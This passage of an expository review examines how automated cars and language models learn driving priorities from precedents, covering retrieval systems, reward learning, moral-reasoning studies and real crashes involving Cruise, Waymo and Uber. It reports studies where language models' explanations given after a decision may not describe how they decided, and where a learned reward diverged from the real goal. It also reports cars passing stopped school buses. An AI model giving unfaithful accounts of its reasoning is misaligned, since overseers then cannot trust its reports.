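The ethicists who watched the videos preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, while those who read the same scenes preferred drivers who broke it. A collision strongly affected verdicts on the written scenes but hardly affected verdicts on the videos. Whether a scene is written or filmed should make no difference to what the driver ought to do, so the priorities should have stayed the same across the two versions. A system trained on the written verdicts would count breaking the rule in a driver's favour. One trained on both sets of verdicts would find almost no effect of rules, because the opposite effects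 nearly cancel out.

This result calls for caution. An earlier study gave the same written scenes to a similar group of philosophers and found support for rule-following, and Cecchini and colleagues have no compelling explanation for the reversal. They also excluded 339 of the 796 ethicists they recruited, mostly for incomplete or uniform answers. An earlier comparison of text, video and virtual reality, which they cite, found no significant differences for life-and-death dilemmas, so the format may matter more when the stakes are low. Even so, anyone collecting verdicts on road scenes should present some of the scenes in both forms before relying on either.

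The strong effect of character raises a different problem. The researchers acknowledge that part of it may come from the films' striking opening scenes of cruelty to a child or a stray dog. But participants were supposed to rate what the driver did, and speeding up at a yellow light is the same manoeuvre whoever does it. An automated car has no history of kindness or cruelty, so a priority learned from such verdicts cannot be applied to it. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that a car could show something like good character through gentle braking and courtesy at intersections. A simpler solution for precedents is to tell reviewers nothing about the driver.

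The first study found that ethicists who favoured virtue, duty or consequences did not differ significantly in how they weighed character, rules and collisions. The researchers reasonably take this as encouraging for designers who want to build on shared judgements, but the ethicists' verdicts depended more on whether they were reading or watching than on the moral theory they preferred.

### Where rain would come in

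Neither the Moral Machine nor Cecchini and colleagues varied the weather or road surface. The Delft experts judged a single cyclist scene, and the labels in the 28-scenario survey refer to manoeuvres. So this research does not show whether people's priorities are the same on wet and dry roads.

In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, people chose between protecting a car's driver and protecting pedestrians. They protected the pedestrians more often as the risk to them rose, and that risk did not have to be as high as the driver's. Rain raises the risk to pedestrians, so if people respond only to risk, rain should change their verdicts but not their priorities.

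That may be too optimistic, because people also respond to how much they know about the risk. In *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, more people wanted the car to swerve when the probabilities were unknown than when they were given. Participants also preferred an emergency stop in the car's own lane as the default, whether or not it led to the best outcome. Drivers rarely know exactly how slippery a wet road is, so verdicts might shift for reasons other than the risk itself.

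An experiment could separate these effects by having one group of reviewers judge a scene in the rain and another judge the same scene in dry weather, with the car's speed adjusted so that the person faces the same risk of injury. Both groups would see the risk stated as a number. If their verdicts still differed, people would be responding to the rain itself, and a designer could not safely apply weights learned in one condition to the other.

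## Tests of language models and trained driving policies

An experiment with two groups of reviewers takes weeks, but a researcher can give a language model a road scene hundreds of times, changing one detail each time. Researchers can test a driving policy, the part of an automated car that turns its observations into actions, the same way. They have recently tested both on cases ranging from real near misses to invented crashes.

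### Near misses sorted by type

*Case-based Reasoning Augmented Large Language Model Framework for Decision Making* (Gan, Dao and Zettsu, 2025) describes CBR-LLM, the system that comes closest to using grouped precedents on real roads. It draws on 1,000 dashcam clips of near misses from a collection at the Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology. Each clip covers about ten seconds before the critical moment and five after it. Software assigns the clip to one of seven risk types, such as a conflict with a pedestrian or a merging vehicle, and a language model writes a short description of the event. The researchers checked all the descriptions by hand, so the results don't include the mistakes a car would make in interpreting the video.

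Each stored case contains the risk type, the description, an analysis of the scene and the manoeuvre the driver used to avoid a crash. For a new event, the system converts the description into a list of numbers and retrieves the stored cases of the same risk type with the most similar lists. A language model reads up to five of these cases, reasons step by step and chooses one of eight manoeuvres, such as emergency braking or braking while steering right. The answer counts as correct if it matches what the human driver did.

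Gan and colleagues first tested eight open models on all 1,000 events without any retrieved cases. Given only the description, Mistral 7B matched the driver in 84.5% of events and Llama 3.3 70B in 93.7%. The researchers then gave the five best models the risk type as well, with these results:

| Conflict with | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek-R1 14B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
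| Pedestrian | 96.5% | 97.2% | 95.7% | 97.2% | 97.6% |
| Vehicle ahead | 93.7% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 93.7% | 98.6% |
| Merging vehicle | 93.0% | 95.1% | 95.1% | 90.9% | 96.7% |
| Opposite turning vehicle | 91.6% | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.6% | 93.9% |
| Vehicle head-on | 90.2% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Adjacent vehicle | 74.8% | 85.3% | 90.2% | 83.9% | 92.8% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 79.7% | 81.1% | 84.6% | 79.7% | 87.3% |
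| All types | 88.5% | 91.4% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 94.1% |

Adding the risk type changed the overall scores only slightly, by −0.9 to +2.5 percentage points, probably because the descriptions already made the type fairly clear. Gan and colleagues report Llama 3.3's 94.1% (0.9412 in the paper) as the best result of their framework, but Llama was given no precedents in that test.

All five models did well with pedestrians and worse with oncoming vehicles. This may be because drivers nearly always brake for a pedestrian, but brake, swerve or do both for an oncoming car. If so, a program that always answered "emergency braking" would also score well with pedestrians. The study does not compare the models with such a program. The clips also continue for five seconds after the critical moment, so some descriptions may contain hints about what the driver did, although one published example contains none.

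### What the retrieved cases added

To test retrieval, the researchers stored 900 events and used the other 100 as new cases. All five models did better with similar stored cases than with randomly chosen ones. Gemma 2 scored 90% with no stored cases, 80% with one random case, 89% with five random cases and 94% with several similar ones. Qwen2.5 scored 87% with either no cases or five random ones, and 90% with five similar ones. DeepSeek-R1, however, became less accurate as the number of cases grew, whether they were similar or random.

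Each percentage point is one of the 100 test events, so Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 got three or four more events right with similar cases than with no cases. The loss from one irrelevant case was larger, with Gemma 2 getting ten more events wrong after reading a random near miss than after reading none.

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from finding a close match and how much from staying within the same risk type. The similar cases always came from the new event's risk type, while a case drawn at random from a library with equal numbers of each type comes from a different type six times out of seven.

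The random cases are the closest the study comes to a test across types, but they are a poor test of transfer. A researcher could run a better test on the same clips by holding out every pedestrian case from the library and comparing the models' answers about pedestrians with and without the remaining vehicle cases. If those cases raised the score, the models would have learned something from them that also applies to pedestrians.

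As designed, the system would have difficulty with the night-time cyclist, because none of the seven risk types is for cyclists. If the software classified the event as a conflict with an adjacent vehicle, the system would retrieve lane-change incidents and could not retrieve the pedestrian cases, whose structure is more relevant. Within a type, the ranking depends on descriptions that include details such as a country road or a clear day, so surface similarity can affect which cases the model receives, as it did with MAC/FAC.

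Matching the driver is not always right either, since a driver who swerved and avoided a crash may have endangered a cyclist when braking would have been enough. All the clips show near misses and all eight manoeuvres are evasive, so the test has no equivalent of the person at the bus stop. In one published example, another car appears at a snow-covered intersection and Llama recommends emergency braking. That is probably right, but the answer does not include when or how hard to brake, so it does not show that the model allowed for the snow.

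### Confucian cases on a simulated highway

CPW-Drive attaches explicit values to its cases. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract keywords from 131 Confucian classics, then reduced the keywords by hand to ten principles: wisdom, righteousness, respect, adaptability, benevolence, courage, moderation, propriety, empathy and trustworthiness. These are closer to virtues than to principles in the sense used so far, since none of them specifies which action is preferable. The researchers then had a language model choose the relevant principles for each scene from a highway simulator, write out its reasoning and pick an action. People corrected or discarded the unsuitable cases, leaving 135.

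At each step of a simulated drive, the system retrieves three cases. The language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro reads them and decides whether to speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. The retrieval compares the positions of vehicles instead of descriptions of them. For one vehicle in the current scene and one in a stored scene, the similarity is

*k* = exp(−Δ*x*² / (4*σ*ₓ²) − Δ*y*² / (4*σ*_y²))

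where Δ*x* is the difference in their positions along the road, Δ*y* the difference across it, *σ*ₓ is 5 m and *σ*_y about 1.15 m. A vehicle in the same lane but 10 m further ahead scores *e*⁻¹, or 0.37, and one at the same distance but a lane over scores 0.10. The system adds up these values over all pairs of vehicles and adjusts the total so that it can compare scenes with different amounts of traffic. It does this for the current positions, with a weight of 0.7, and for the expected positions one second later, with a weight of 0.3.

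Comparing vehicles' positions and speeds avoids a weakness of searching by text. The simulator's descriptions all follow the same template, so in the researchers' example, a text search found scenes with the right number of vehicles but often in the wrong lanes. Positions and speeds come closer to capturing structural similarity because they determine which vehicles are in the way of others. But the method would treat an ambulance and a delivery van in the same position as identical.

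Bi and colleagues tested CPW-Drive in three traffic settings, with 200 runs of 30 steps in each setting. A run succeeded if the car had no collision. They compared CPW-Drive with three earlier systems (DriveLikeAHuman, DiLu and LimSim++, all using DeepSeek-V4-Pro) and with altered versions of CPW-Drive.

| Version | Light traffic, 4 lanes | Denser, 5 lanes | Densest, 5 lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% |
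| Cases found by text search | 84.5% | 74.5% | 61.0% |
| Cases without principles | 85.5% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Cases without principles, plus advice to be cautious | 93.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
| List of principles, no cases | 92.0% | 82.0% | 69.5% |
| No retrieval | 84.0% | 70.0% | 57.0% |
| Best earlier system | 85.0% | 63.5% | 47.0% |

Removing retrieval lowered the success rate by 9, 16 and 15 percentage points, but it also removed the principles, which the model normally gets from the retrieved cases. When the researchers put the ten principles in the instructions and retrieved nothing, success was only 1, 4 and 2.5 points below the full system. These gaps could be due to chance, since the scores had standard deviations of about five to seven points between rounds of 20 runs. For avoiding collisions, a list of ten words was therefore nearly as useful as 135 worked cases. Bi and colleagues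 argue that the cases make the car drive less timidly, because with the list alone it drove more slowly relative to other traffic and changed lanes less.

Caution does not explain the whole effect, because the version with advice to be cautious did as well as the full system in light traffic but much worse in the densest traffic. CPW-Drive also beat the best earlier system in the two denser settings even without retrieval, so the cases do not explain its whole lead over earlier systems.

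It is less clear whether the system learned any priorities from its cases. In one stored case, a vehicle 43 m ahead is braking, and the recommended action is to carry on without changing speed or lane. The case lists six of the ten principles in support, including moderation, empathy and respect. The same principles could easily support slowing down. In Horty's reason model, this case would establish no priority among the six, because they all support the same action.

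As a further check, the researchers used an existing automatic evaluation to score 40 decisions for agreement with Confucian values. The average was 4.4 out of 5. The evaluation covered the reasoning as well as the action, so a decision whose reasoning mentions benevolence and propriety will probably score well whatever the car does.

The test scenes used different random seeds from the stored cases but came from the same simulator. They contained only highway traffic, with no pedestrians, cyclists or crosswalks, so the results show that retrieval can help with new arrangements of familiar vehicles. The system's speed is also an obstacle to real use, because it took about 20 seconds on average to decide what to do in the next second of driving.

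### Learning from two raters

Some systems learn priorities during training and do not look up cases when they drive. The Ethical Decision Head, the collision system that Mbrice and colleagues trained, learns from a reward with two active parts:

*R* = 0.3 *R*_base + 0.7 *R*_learned

The first part encodes basic safety constraints. The second comes from the two raters, who compared pairs of manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one in each pair. A reward model gives each manoeuvre a score. The same logistic function used in models of the Moral Machine data then converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one manoeuvre to the other. The driving policy receives 40 numbers describing the scene, including how many pedestrians are on each path, and then stays on course, swerves left or swerves right.

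Under the theory that minimises casualties, the correct action was to swerve left in 100 of the 200 scenarios, stay on course in 60 and swerve right in 40. The trained policy never swerved left. Always swerving left would have been correct in half of the scenarios, which is better than the policy's 42.5% on the test set.

Mbrice and colleagues think the policy behaves as it does because the raters disliked redirecting harm and admired self-sacrifice. That may be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why the policy swerves right and never left, since both swerves redirect harm. A fault in the learned reward seems at least as likely a cause. The researchers' plot shows the learned reward levelling off while performance on the actual goal kept falling, which they describe as overfitting to noise in the preferences. Their conclusion that the system learned ethics as people practise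 it therefore goes too far.

A policy trained directly on the simulator's reward, without the human ratings, reached a peak accuracy of 90.3%. Each of the 40 test scenarios is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a single test could not produce that score, and it probably comes from the training curve. The task was simple, because the policy received the number of pedestrians on each path and mainly had to find the smallest. A high score shows that the training method works on this task, but it is not evidence that the policy would handle a new kind of scene.

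### Limiting the risk to everyone

In Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the priorities come from a formula that the designers chose. Their agent, EthicAR, earns rewards for keeping to a target speed, making progress and driving smoothly, but it must also keep a separate ethical cost below a limit. To calculate this cost, the researchers estimate the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would cause. Harm depends on the effective collision speed. For road user *A* in a collision with *B*, this is

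Δ*v*_A = *m*_B / (*m*_A + *m*_B) × √(*v*_A² + *v*_B² − 2*v*_A*v*_B cos *α*)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and *α* is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the effective speed is about 48 km/h for the pedestrian and 2 km/h for the car. The formula thus recognises that the pedestrian will be hurt far more, without needing a special rule about pedestrians.

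The ethical cost is a weighted sum of three quantities:

*J* = *ω*_B *J*_B + *ω*_E *J*_E + *ω*_M *J*_M

*J*_B is the average risk, *J*_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, and *J*_M depends on the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. These measures can rank manoeuvres differently. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes two people to a risk of 0.10 each, and another exposes one of them to 0.02 and the other to 0.14. The second has a lower average risk (0.08 instead of 0.10) but a larger difference (0.12 instead of zero). The agent's preference depends on the weights, which the designers have to justify without appealing to precedents. This approach is similar to the ethical goal functions that Reed and colleagues proposed.

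Under the ordinary reward, the agent loses 15 points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, 15 for leaving the road, and 10 for hitting another vehicle. Driving onto an empty verge therefore carries the same penalty as running someone over, so the agent relies on the ethical cost to distinguish them.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, and the ethical cost was close to zero for most of training. Li and Okhrin therefore replayed the most informative moments more often, including the high-risk ones. Without this step, the agent did not learn to stay within the cost limit.

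The researchers trained their agents on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains traffic recorded in six US cities, and tested them on 75 others. The table gives average risk scores at the strictest cost limit, 0.6. The agent with no ethical cost used a similar learning method without a cost limit.

| Ethical cost during training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
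| None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Risk to the car only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Risk to everyone | 0.029 | 0.071 |

An agent that counted only the risk to its own car still reduced the risk to others by three quarters, presumably because avoiding a collision usually protects both sides. Counting everyone's risk reduced it further, but the results varied widely, with standard deviations about as large as the averages.

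Li and Okhrin emphasise that protecting others also made the car itself safer, which was true at the two stricter limits. At the loosest limit, the agent that counted only its own risk had the safer car, with a score of 0.025 against 0.031. Ethics and self-interest seem to agree much of the time in ordinary traffic, so driving there shows little about how a system handles conflicts between them.

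The test also scored the agents with the risk formula they had learned to minimise. It therefore shows that they learned the formula well enough to apply it in unseen traffic from the same dataset, but not that people would agree with their decisions or that the agents could handle a held-out group such as night-time cyclists.

One of Li and Okhrin's case studies resembles the cyclist scene that experts judged for Suryana and colleagues. In both, the car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. The opposite lane was empty in the experts' scene, and a clear majority recommended overtaking. In Li and Okhrin's scene, the opposite lane was full of traffic. The comparison agents tried to overtake, while EthicAR stayed behind the cyclist, which is clearly better. The two scenes are nearly a matched pair, but the case study includes only the one where the car should wait, so an agent that never overtook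 cyclists would look just as good.

EthicAR would also have trouble with the matched pair at the bus stop. Its input includes the relative position and speed of up to four nearby pedestrians or cyclists, but not where they are looking or why they are standing there, so the two pedestrians would produce identical inputs.

### The reasons language models give

Language models can at least read that someone is waiting for a bus, and they can give reasons for what they would do. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons given by many models, including GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek R1, in 640 dilemmas based on the Moral Machine.

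Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, sorted the reasons into 16 kinds. Eight were consequentialist, meaning they concerned outcomes such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning they concerned duties or rules such as treating people equally, obeying the law or protecting the vulnerable. The model's labels agreed fairly well with human labels on a sample of answers.

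The researchers asked for the reasoning either before or after the decision. They also scored each model from 0 to 1 on how consistently it saved the larger group.

| Order | Consequentialist share of reasons | Score for saving the larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then decision | 53% | 0.79 |
| Decision, then reasons | 62% | 0.64 |

Models that decided before giving reasons cited outcomes more often than models that reasoned first, yet they saved fewer people. Reasons given before the decision also predicted the choice better. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given afterwards may just satisfy the request for an explanation rather than describe how the model decided. Anyone using a language model to write reasons for road precedents should therefore ask for the reasons before the decision, though even those may not describe what produced the answer.

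On average, the models' reasoning before a decision was split almost evenly between deontological and consequentialist reasons, although Samway and colleagues describe it as mainly deontological. About 68% of the reasons given before deciding were consequentialist in dilemmas about age, compared with 43% in those about gender. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed. This contrast was stronger in models that did better on a general knowledge test.

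The researchers interpret the contrast as models adapting their ethical framework to the situation, but a fixed rule could also produce it. A model that always saves more people, and treats everyone as equal when the numbers are the same, would cite the number of lives in one kind of dilemma and equality in the other without changing its priorities. Anyone comparing reasons across scenario groups needs to allow for this, because different features can be relevant in different groups.

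The researchers compared six models trained to deliberate before answering with their closest ordinary versions, and all six scored higher for saving the larger group. QwQ 32B scored 0.93, compared with 0.77 for Qwen 2.5 32B, its ordinary counterpart. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning scored 0.87, compared with 0.58 for the original. The deliberating models may well be better at applying a numerical rule, but the dilemmas had only two options and their outcomes were certain, so the results don't show whether these models would weigh a small risk to a cyclist against a long delay more consistently.

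### Wording, order and irrelevant details

Asking for the decision before the reasons lowered the score for saving the larger group by 0.15, although the order doesn't change the traffic scene. In *CARE-Drive*, the requested length of the explanation affected overtaking, although it is just as irrelevant to the scene. A verdict that depends on the wording of the prompt in this way is a poor precedent, because a new prompt might reverse it even if the scene stays the same.

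Several recent studies, none of them about driving, use methods that would help detect this. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) asks models which of two acts is morally worse and presents each pair in both orders, because models can favour an answer for its position. People's moral judgements also change with order and wording, and the study notes that it is unsettled whether the effect is larger in language models. In the cyclist scene, a researcher could list "overtake" first in half the runs and "stay behind" first in the rest, and keep the verdict as a precedent only if it was the same in both orders.

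*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) instead places irrelevant material before existing moral questions. The idea comes from psychology experiments in which background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls affected people's judgements. The study notes that many moral benchmarks assume a model's preferences stay stable across situations with similar moral features. Transfer depends on the same assumption. A road test could check it by adding a paragraph about the passenger's breakfast before the cyclist scene and seeing whether the car still acts the same way.

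Changing the scene itself needs more care. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rewrites each dilemma by removing a background sentence or changing one trivial detail. Its instructions give changing a sunny day to a rainy one as an example of a trivial change. That is reasonable for a dilemma about keeping a friend's secret, but rain lengthens a car's stopping distance. A researcher adapting the method to driving would have to stop treating weather as trivial, or first check whether the longer stopping distance affects the dilemma.

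The number of runs also affects what a test can detect. If a model overtakes in about half of its runs, a test with 30 runs has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. It could detect the large changes in *CARE-Drive* but could easily miss the effect of an irrelevant detail that changed one decision in ten. With 400 runs, the margin falls to about five points.

### Fine-tuning and carry-over

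Fine-tuning means giving a trained model further training on selected examples. To test transfer directly, a researcher could fine-tune a model on precedents about one kind of road conflict and test it on another. The available evidence is less direct. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes agents towards rational and moral preferences and evaluates them on dilemmas about an automated car, such as whether to protect its passengers or minimise total casualties. In some versions the respondent is in the car, in others someone else is, and the passengers may include family members or coworkers.

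Those variations help distinguish learning a consistent principle from a general change in answers. If an agent has learned to give everyone's life equal weight, it should give the same verdict whether the scenario puts it or a stranger in the car. If it protects strangers less than itself, fine-tuning may have changed its answers without teaching it impartiality.

Samway and colleagues also compared four models before and after preference tuning, which fine-tunes a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. All four became more likely to save the larger group. The score rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for Tülu 3 70B, from 0.59 to 0.65 for OLMo 2 13B and from 0.50 to 0.62 for Instella 3B. After tuning, the three larger models gave more deontological reasons, while the smallest gave more consequentialist ones.

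General training could have affected the verdicts about cars here, but the researchers suggest that the preference data may already favour saving larger groups. If the data contains similar dilemmas, the models may have learned the answer directly rather than through transfer. A researcher who wrote the fine-tuning examples from scratch could rule out similar dilemmas in those examples, but not in the model's earlier training data.

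That earlier training is a particular problem with driving, because a language model has been trained on a lot of text about giving way to cyclists and will probably handle the night-time cyclist correctly before it is shown the twenty rainy precedents. To test whether the model can learn a priority from precedents, a researcher needs one it does not already have, such as an invented local rule that electric delivery carts give way to anyone carrying a load. The precedents could show the rule only at crosswalks, and the test could use driveways and car parks. Comparing the model's answers before and after fine-tuning would show how far it had generalised the new priority.

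## What vehicles on the road have done in deceptively familiar situations

Automated cars on public roads have met situations that looked familiar but called for a different response. Their mistakes show how a response that suits one class of situations can fail in another. They are not evidence about reasoning ethically from precedents, which the cars were not designed to do. Investigators have reconstructed what happened in three cases.

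### A side collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated the car and commissioned two reports, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one on the technical causes from the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

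The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She enters the crosswalk | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 22 km/h |
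| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her and she stops in the Nissan's lane | still accelerating |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 m ahead | 30 km/h |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car sends commands to brake and steer | 31 km/h |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her and registers a side impact | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It stops, with her underneath | 0 |
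| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over | up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good | 0 |

Pulling over is sensible after a minor side collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, but it is a terrible response when someone is under the car. The pedestrian's position should have changed what the car did, but the software had misclassified the event.

According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, but then misclassified the collision. In Koopman's timeline, however, the car lost track of the pedestrian two seconds before hitting her and recognised her only intermittently after that. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that a side camera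 showed her feet and lower legs from the impact to the final stop. The car briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them, so perception failed as well as the classification of the collision.

The car's priorities were also at fault. It had braked because something unidentified was in front of it, and its software was designed to treat such an object as a possible vulnerable road user. After the collision, that possibility no longer kept the car from moving. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before the remote staff could look at the scene. If it had waited for them, the wrong classification would have done much less harm. The manoeuvre also served no purpose, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb. A location error kept it from detecting this.

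The car made an earlier mistake 4.8 seconds before the impact. Its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but its software did not check whether the two might collide. Cruise staff later said it was unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. Koopman replies that a pedestrian stuck in traffic was already a warning, and that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

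The car had also accelerated during the 2.6 seconds she was in its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the extra speed later left less time for the brakes to act. With the dry-road friction value used earlier, a car at 30 km/h needs 4.9 m of braking to stop, so to stop within 6.6 m its brakes would have had to act within 0.2 seconds. At 22 km/h, the car's speed when she left its lane, they could have taken 0.65 seconds.

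### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm. Other drivers generally have to stop and wait until the arm folds back. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA)'s *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an incident in Atlanta on 22 September. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street and came to a halt. It then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the bus's left side, past the extended stop arm.

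Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no such incidents until an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could classify a car yielding to a school bus as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the road.

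A car should clear the way for a bus that is trying to move, but it should stay stopped while a bus is loading children. The cars had often perceived enough to stop at first. They then classified the scene as "I am blocking a priority vehicle", and the priority attached to that class overrode the duty to remain stopped. The bus's lights and stop arm should have prevented this. The mistake is nearly the reverse of the earlier bus-stop example, in which the car should clear the lane for an ambulance.

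Between 5 and 17 November 2025, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that they would no longer prioritise moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It filed the recall in December. In Horty's reason model, the update gives an active stop signal priority over the risk of impeding another vehicle. This priority also seems to apply when an ambulance is waiting behind the car, which is probably right while children are crossing.

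Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses after software updates. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) cites a letter in which the Austin school district counted five violations in November. In one incident the district complained about, a car drove past while a student was still in the road. Some of the cars involved in November may not have been updated yet, but that cannot explain what happened in January.

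The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. A Waymo car coming from the opposite direction stopped for a school bus that was loading students and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms.

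The car sent a query about the right feature and received a false answer. Nothing in the findings suggests that its priorities were wrong, so the November update could not have prevented this violation. It is unclear why the car needed to send the query. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo and the district met in December to review data on light patterns, so difficulty recognising the signals may have been part of the problem.

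Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so a system that learned from the traffic around it that morning would have learned to pass the bus.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports a further case on 25 March 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but few school buses run in the summer and police do not cite every violation.

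The violations continued after the update. It may still have corrected the fault it was meant to fix, and the inquiry is supposed to establish what caused the later incidents. We can't tell from the number of buses passed alone whether the vehicles had the wrong priority or misjudged the lights.

### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

The third case dates from March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from a crosswalk. The NTSB found in its 2019 final report that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h, so it was then nearly 110 m away, and by the stopping-distance formula it needed less than 40 m to stop on a dry road.

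The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements to predict where she was going. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for a second, a precaution against false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

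Her steady movement towards the car's lane should have changed the car's response. The sensors detected this movement, so the failure was mainly in classification and prediction. Software designed as if pedestrians cross only at crosswalks has the same problem as a learner trained only on the twenty rainy precedents, although here the assumption came from the design rather than from a misleading correlation in training data. There is no sign that the software gave the wrong weight to a pedestrian's life. It did not identify her as a pedestrian, so it never applied whatever priority it gave to pedestrians.

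### Grouping scenes by legal status

A school bus looks much the same when it is waiting in traffic and when it is letting children off, but its legal status for other drivers changes as soon as the lights flash and the arm extends. Traffic law often groups scenes by road users' duties to one another rather than by appearance. The duty to stop can also depend on the road. The NTSB notes that the street in Austin was undivided, and Texas law does not require drivers on the opposite side of a divided road to stop. Two scenes with the same bus and extended arm can therefore form a matched pair that differs only in the median.

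Grouping scenes by legal status also brings together scenes that look different. California's rule on slowing for pedestrians covers both marked and unmarked crosswalks, so a painted crossing and a plain street corner can belong to the same group. Grouping precedents this way is more likely to keep scenes with the same duties together than grouping them by rain or road surface.

A pedestrian's legal status can still mislead a designer who mistakes one rule for the whole law. The Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for state traffic laws, gives pedestrians in a crosswalk the right of way. It also requires every driver to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian, whatever the other rules say. The women in Tempe and San Francisco may both have lacked the right of way, but drivers still owed them due care. Uber's design separated pedestrians in a crosswalk from those outside one, as the first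 rule does, and assumed that people would cross only where they were allowed to.

Florida law presumes that the rear driver in a rear-end collision was negligent. A court listed three circumstances that can rebut this presumption: the rear vehicle had a mechanical failure, the front vehicle stopped or changed lanes unexpectedly, or the front vehicle had stopped illegally. Photographs of the damage might be identical in all of these cases.

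### Deriving behaviour from the duty of care

A group from Ford and Stanford University proposes to take a car's priorities from this body of law. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, treat traffic law and the court decisions around it as a social contract. Their principles, in order of priority, are:

- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
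- It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else's duty of care suffers.
- Otherwise it obeys explicit traffic rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, it may choose manoeuvres that keep traffic moving without unreasonable risk.

D'Amato and colleagues base the permission to break a rule on the legal defence of necessity, which excuses an offence that was the only reasonable way to prevent a greater harm. They cite a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, in which the judge wrote that nobody need bleed to death for the sake of the vehicle code. Their principle is narrower than the defence because it applies only to imminent collisions, so the car could not speed to a hospital. GenEth, by contrast, learned from its ethicist to let a driver do so.

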